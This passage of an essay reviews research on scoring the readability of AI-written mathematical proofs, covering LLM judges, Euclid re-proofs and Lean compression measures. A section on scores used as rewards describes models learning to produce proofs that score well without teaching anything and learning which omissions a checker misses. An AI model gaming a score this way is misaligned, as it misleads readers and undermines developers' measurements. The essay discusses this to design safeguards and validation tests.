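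GPT-OSS-120B judged its own solutions along with the others and didn't obviously favour them, giving them one of the lowest ratings for cognitive simplicity, 1098. It gave its highest rating to GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model. There are too few human comparisons to show whether similarities in style between the two models raised GPT-5.4's rating.

A judge may also miss gaps. When the researchers examined GPT-OSS-120B's completeness check on 200 solutions, they found 13 mistakes. In 10 of them, the model had accepted a solution that omitted an important step. These mistakes do the most harm to readers who are least able to supply the missing step themselves.

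These difficulties get worse when a problem has no known answer. Petrov and colleagues first planned to use problems that ask for a proof, but the judges they could afford were too inaccurate or favoured particular models. Research proofs also have no final answer to check against, so ProofRank can't yet score them reliably.

### Comparing AI proofs with Euclid's

Another approach is to measure how far AI proofs differ from human ones, without asking a judge which is better. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. A proof could cite only earlier propositions and Euclid's definitions, postulates and common notions, such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. The models were not given the human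 proofs, although their training data presumably included the *Elements*.

Li and colleagues compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items on the two lists combined. If one proof cites Propositions 4, 5 and 8, and another cites Propositions 4 and 5 and two definitions, they share two of five items, so the similarity is 0.4. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

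The average similarity was about 0.68 between two runs of Opus and 0.37 between Opus and Heath. The first figure only shows that Opus is consistent with itself, but Li and colleagues report that different models also tended to resemble one another more than they resembled Heath. The study had no second human author for comparison, and two people writing their own proofs of Euclid's propositions might also score 0.37.

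About 40% of Opus's citations were to foundations, compared with 13% of Heath's. Opus also cited material from further back. If we number the propositions in order, the average distance between a proposition and what it cites was 111 for Opus and 86 for Heath. Foundations increase this distance because many of them come at the very beginning, but Opus still cited further back even when we count only propositions. Heath's proofs were also shorter, averaging 314 words, compared with 375 for GPT-6 Astra, 568 for Opus and 702 for Fable.

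Li and colleagues describe this style as "building from the ground up". Part of the difference arises because the models had to list everything they used, while Heath leaves some of it implicit. About 68% of Opus's proofs followed the same route as Heath's at a different level of detail, and only 27% took a different route. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

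They suggest that citations to distant material make a proof harder to read, but they did not test this on readers. Proposition 5.18, where Opus and Heath cite nothing in common, shows why this is uncertain. It states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Heath's proof is by contradiction and relies on three earlier propositions. Opus argues directly from Euclid's definition, by which the ratios of a to b and c to d are equal if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma compares with nb in the same way (larger, equal or smaller) as mc compares with nd.

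One such argument compares m(a + b) with nb. If m is at least n, then m(a + b) is larger than nb, and likewise m(c + d) is larger than nd. Otherwise we can subtract mb from both sides and compare ma with (n − m)b, which by assumption gives the same result as comparing mc with (n − m)d. A reader who knows the earlier propositions well may prefer Heath's proof, but the direct one is probably easier for someone who has just learned the definition, and a score that rewarded similarity to Heath's proof would mislead that reader.

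### Unused compression in Lean proofs

Lean proofs allow more exact measurements. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measures how little repetition a proof contains.

In logic, a proof contains a cut when it proves an intermediate claim and then uses it. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed that we can always remove cuts by copying the claim's proof into every place that uses the claim. If a claim takes 20 steps to prove and the argument uses it three times, the cut-free proof contains those 20 steps three times, so proving the claim separately and reusing it saves about 40 steps. If the argument uses the claim only once, proving it separately saves no steps.

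Aryal starts from the cut-free proof and calculates two smaller sizes. The first is the proof's size with only those of the author's claims that save space. The second is its size when any other repeated piece worth naming is named too. Suppose the cut-free proof has 1,000 steps, the author's claims reduce it to 500, and naming every useful piece would reduce it to 250. The author has halved the proof once when it could have been halved twice, and so has used half of the available compression. In general, if S is the cut-free size, A the size with the author's claims, and G the size with every useful piece named, the share of available compression used is log(S/A) divided by log(S/G). For a whole library, Aryal sums each logarithm over all the proofs before dividing.

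| Lean proofs | Share used, all proofs | Share used, proofs without automation |
|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Two human research efforts | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's October release (96 projects) | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing, by the AI system Gauss | 14% | 33% |

Some Lean tactics prove a fact automatically and generate a long, repetitive derivation that the author can't reorganise. OpenAI's proofs use such tactics about five times as often as mathlib's, which could explain the gap. The last column therefore leaves out every proof that calls them, and the gap narrows but doesn't close. The human research projects are also an important control, because reviewers polish mathlib's proofs before accepting them.

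For a typical proof the difference is small. Only 1.1% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 0.1% of mathlib's, could be cut to half their size or less by sharing repeated parts that the author had missed. The measure counts only exact repetition, so it leaves out a general lemma that covers several different cases, although such a lemma may be the most useful part of the proof. It also describes the full derivation that Lean's kernel checks, which people rarely read.

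Aryal also found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs are larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of mathlib's. *ImProver* would count these claims towards readability, whereas a measure based on size would treat them as clutter. For example, suppose that a ≤ b and b ≤ c, and we want to show that a ≤ c + 1. Stating a ≤ c first makes the proof longer, but it may well help a beginner. Nobody has tested either measure on readers, so we can't say which one to follow.

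### When a score becomes a reward

Training a model on a readability score can produce proofs that score well without being easy to follow. ProofRank's correctness check prevents the crudest case, a simple argument that is wrong, but every measure in this section, including ProofRank, still allows a correct proof that teaches the reader nothing.

| Score | Reader it could mislead | Correct proof that would score well and teach nothing |
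|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | A beginner who needs the steps spelled out | The short proof of Carleman's inequality, with no reason for its strange definition |
| Computational ease | A checker who wants every calculation shown | A proof that cites a powerful theorem and never shows why it holds |
| Cognitive simplicity | An expert looking for new ideas | The induction proof for 1 + 4 + 9 + ... + n², which never shows where the formula came from |
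| Diversity | Someone who will read only one proof | Four proofs by different techniques, all equally mysterious |
| Adaptivity | A student who doesn't know when a technique is useful | A geometry proof that uses complex numbers as requested but never says why they help |
| Similarity to human citations | A beginner who hasn't learned the later propositions | A muddled paragraph that cites exactly what Heath cites |
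| Short citation distance | A reader who takes the lemma before a theorem for an independent result | A proof that moves the whole argument into a lemma just before the theorem and cites it |
| Share of compression used | Anyone who wants the main idea | A Lean proof that gives every repeated block a name such as h217 |

Conciseness is a worse measure than the table suggests, because it directly penalises motivation. The instruction is to cut everything the logical argument doesn't need. Suppose the short proof of Carleman's inequality takes 150 words and Pólya's search takes 600. The logic doesn't need the failed attempt, the diagnosis or the reasons for each choice, so a thorough editor would cut the search to the same 150 words. The search would then have a ratio of 4, worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro's average, while the short proof would score a perfect 1.

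Combining the scores wouldn't solve this. The short proof of Carleman's inequality is concise, needs little calculation and uses only standard techniques, so it would score well on all three of ProofRank's measures for single proofs. None of those measures covers whether a proof explains where its ideas come from. Adding an LLM judge for motivation would bring back the problem of invented reasons.

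ProofRank's experiments with prompts show the problem on a small scale. Many models left out steps that the proof needed when they were merely asked to be brief. Reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on a model, over thousands of attempts. The completeness check would catch many of the missing steps, but the model would also learn which omissions the check tends to miss. A small verifier of the kind used in prover–verifier games changes during training, so the prover can't exploit the same weakness forever.

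### What would justify using a score?

The evidence a readability score needs depends on how the score is used. The finding that an editor could remove more than two thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's text is about the text, so it needs only a check that the shortened versions keep the argument. A second language model judged that 94.1% of the shortened solutions in ProofRank kept it.

To recommend a model to students, we would need to know that students understand higher-scoring proofs better. Researchers could take 30 theorems, prepare two correct proofs of each with different scores, and give students comprehension tests of the kind described earlier. The study must compare proofs of the same theorem, because easy theorems would otherwise produce both high scores and good test results, making the score look useful even if it measured only difficulty. It would also need to report results for each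 audience separately, as Petrov and colleagues propose, because a score that predicts understanding among researchers might predict confusion among first-year students.

Using the score as a reward requires a further test, on proofs selected for high scores. A simple version needs no training. A model writes 64 correct proofs of a theorem, and each reader receives one chosen at random, the highest-scoring of four, or the highest-scoring of all 64. If understanding improves from the random choice to the best of four but falls with the best of 64, developers know roughly how strongly they can select for the score before it stops predicting what readers understand. If understanding never improves, the score shouldn't be used as a reward.

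A readability score that passes an initial test would still need checking during training, with new theorems and readers whose answers never influence the model, because a new model's outputs may exploit a weakness in the score that the old model's did not. For undergraduate proofs, developers could run these checks with a few hundred students. Research proofs have far fewer qualified readers, and a score validated on students could favour detail that specialists find tedious.
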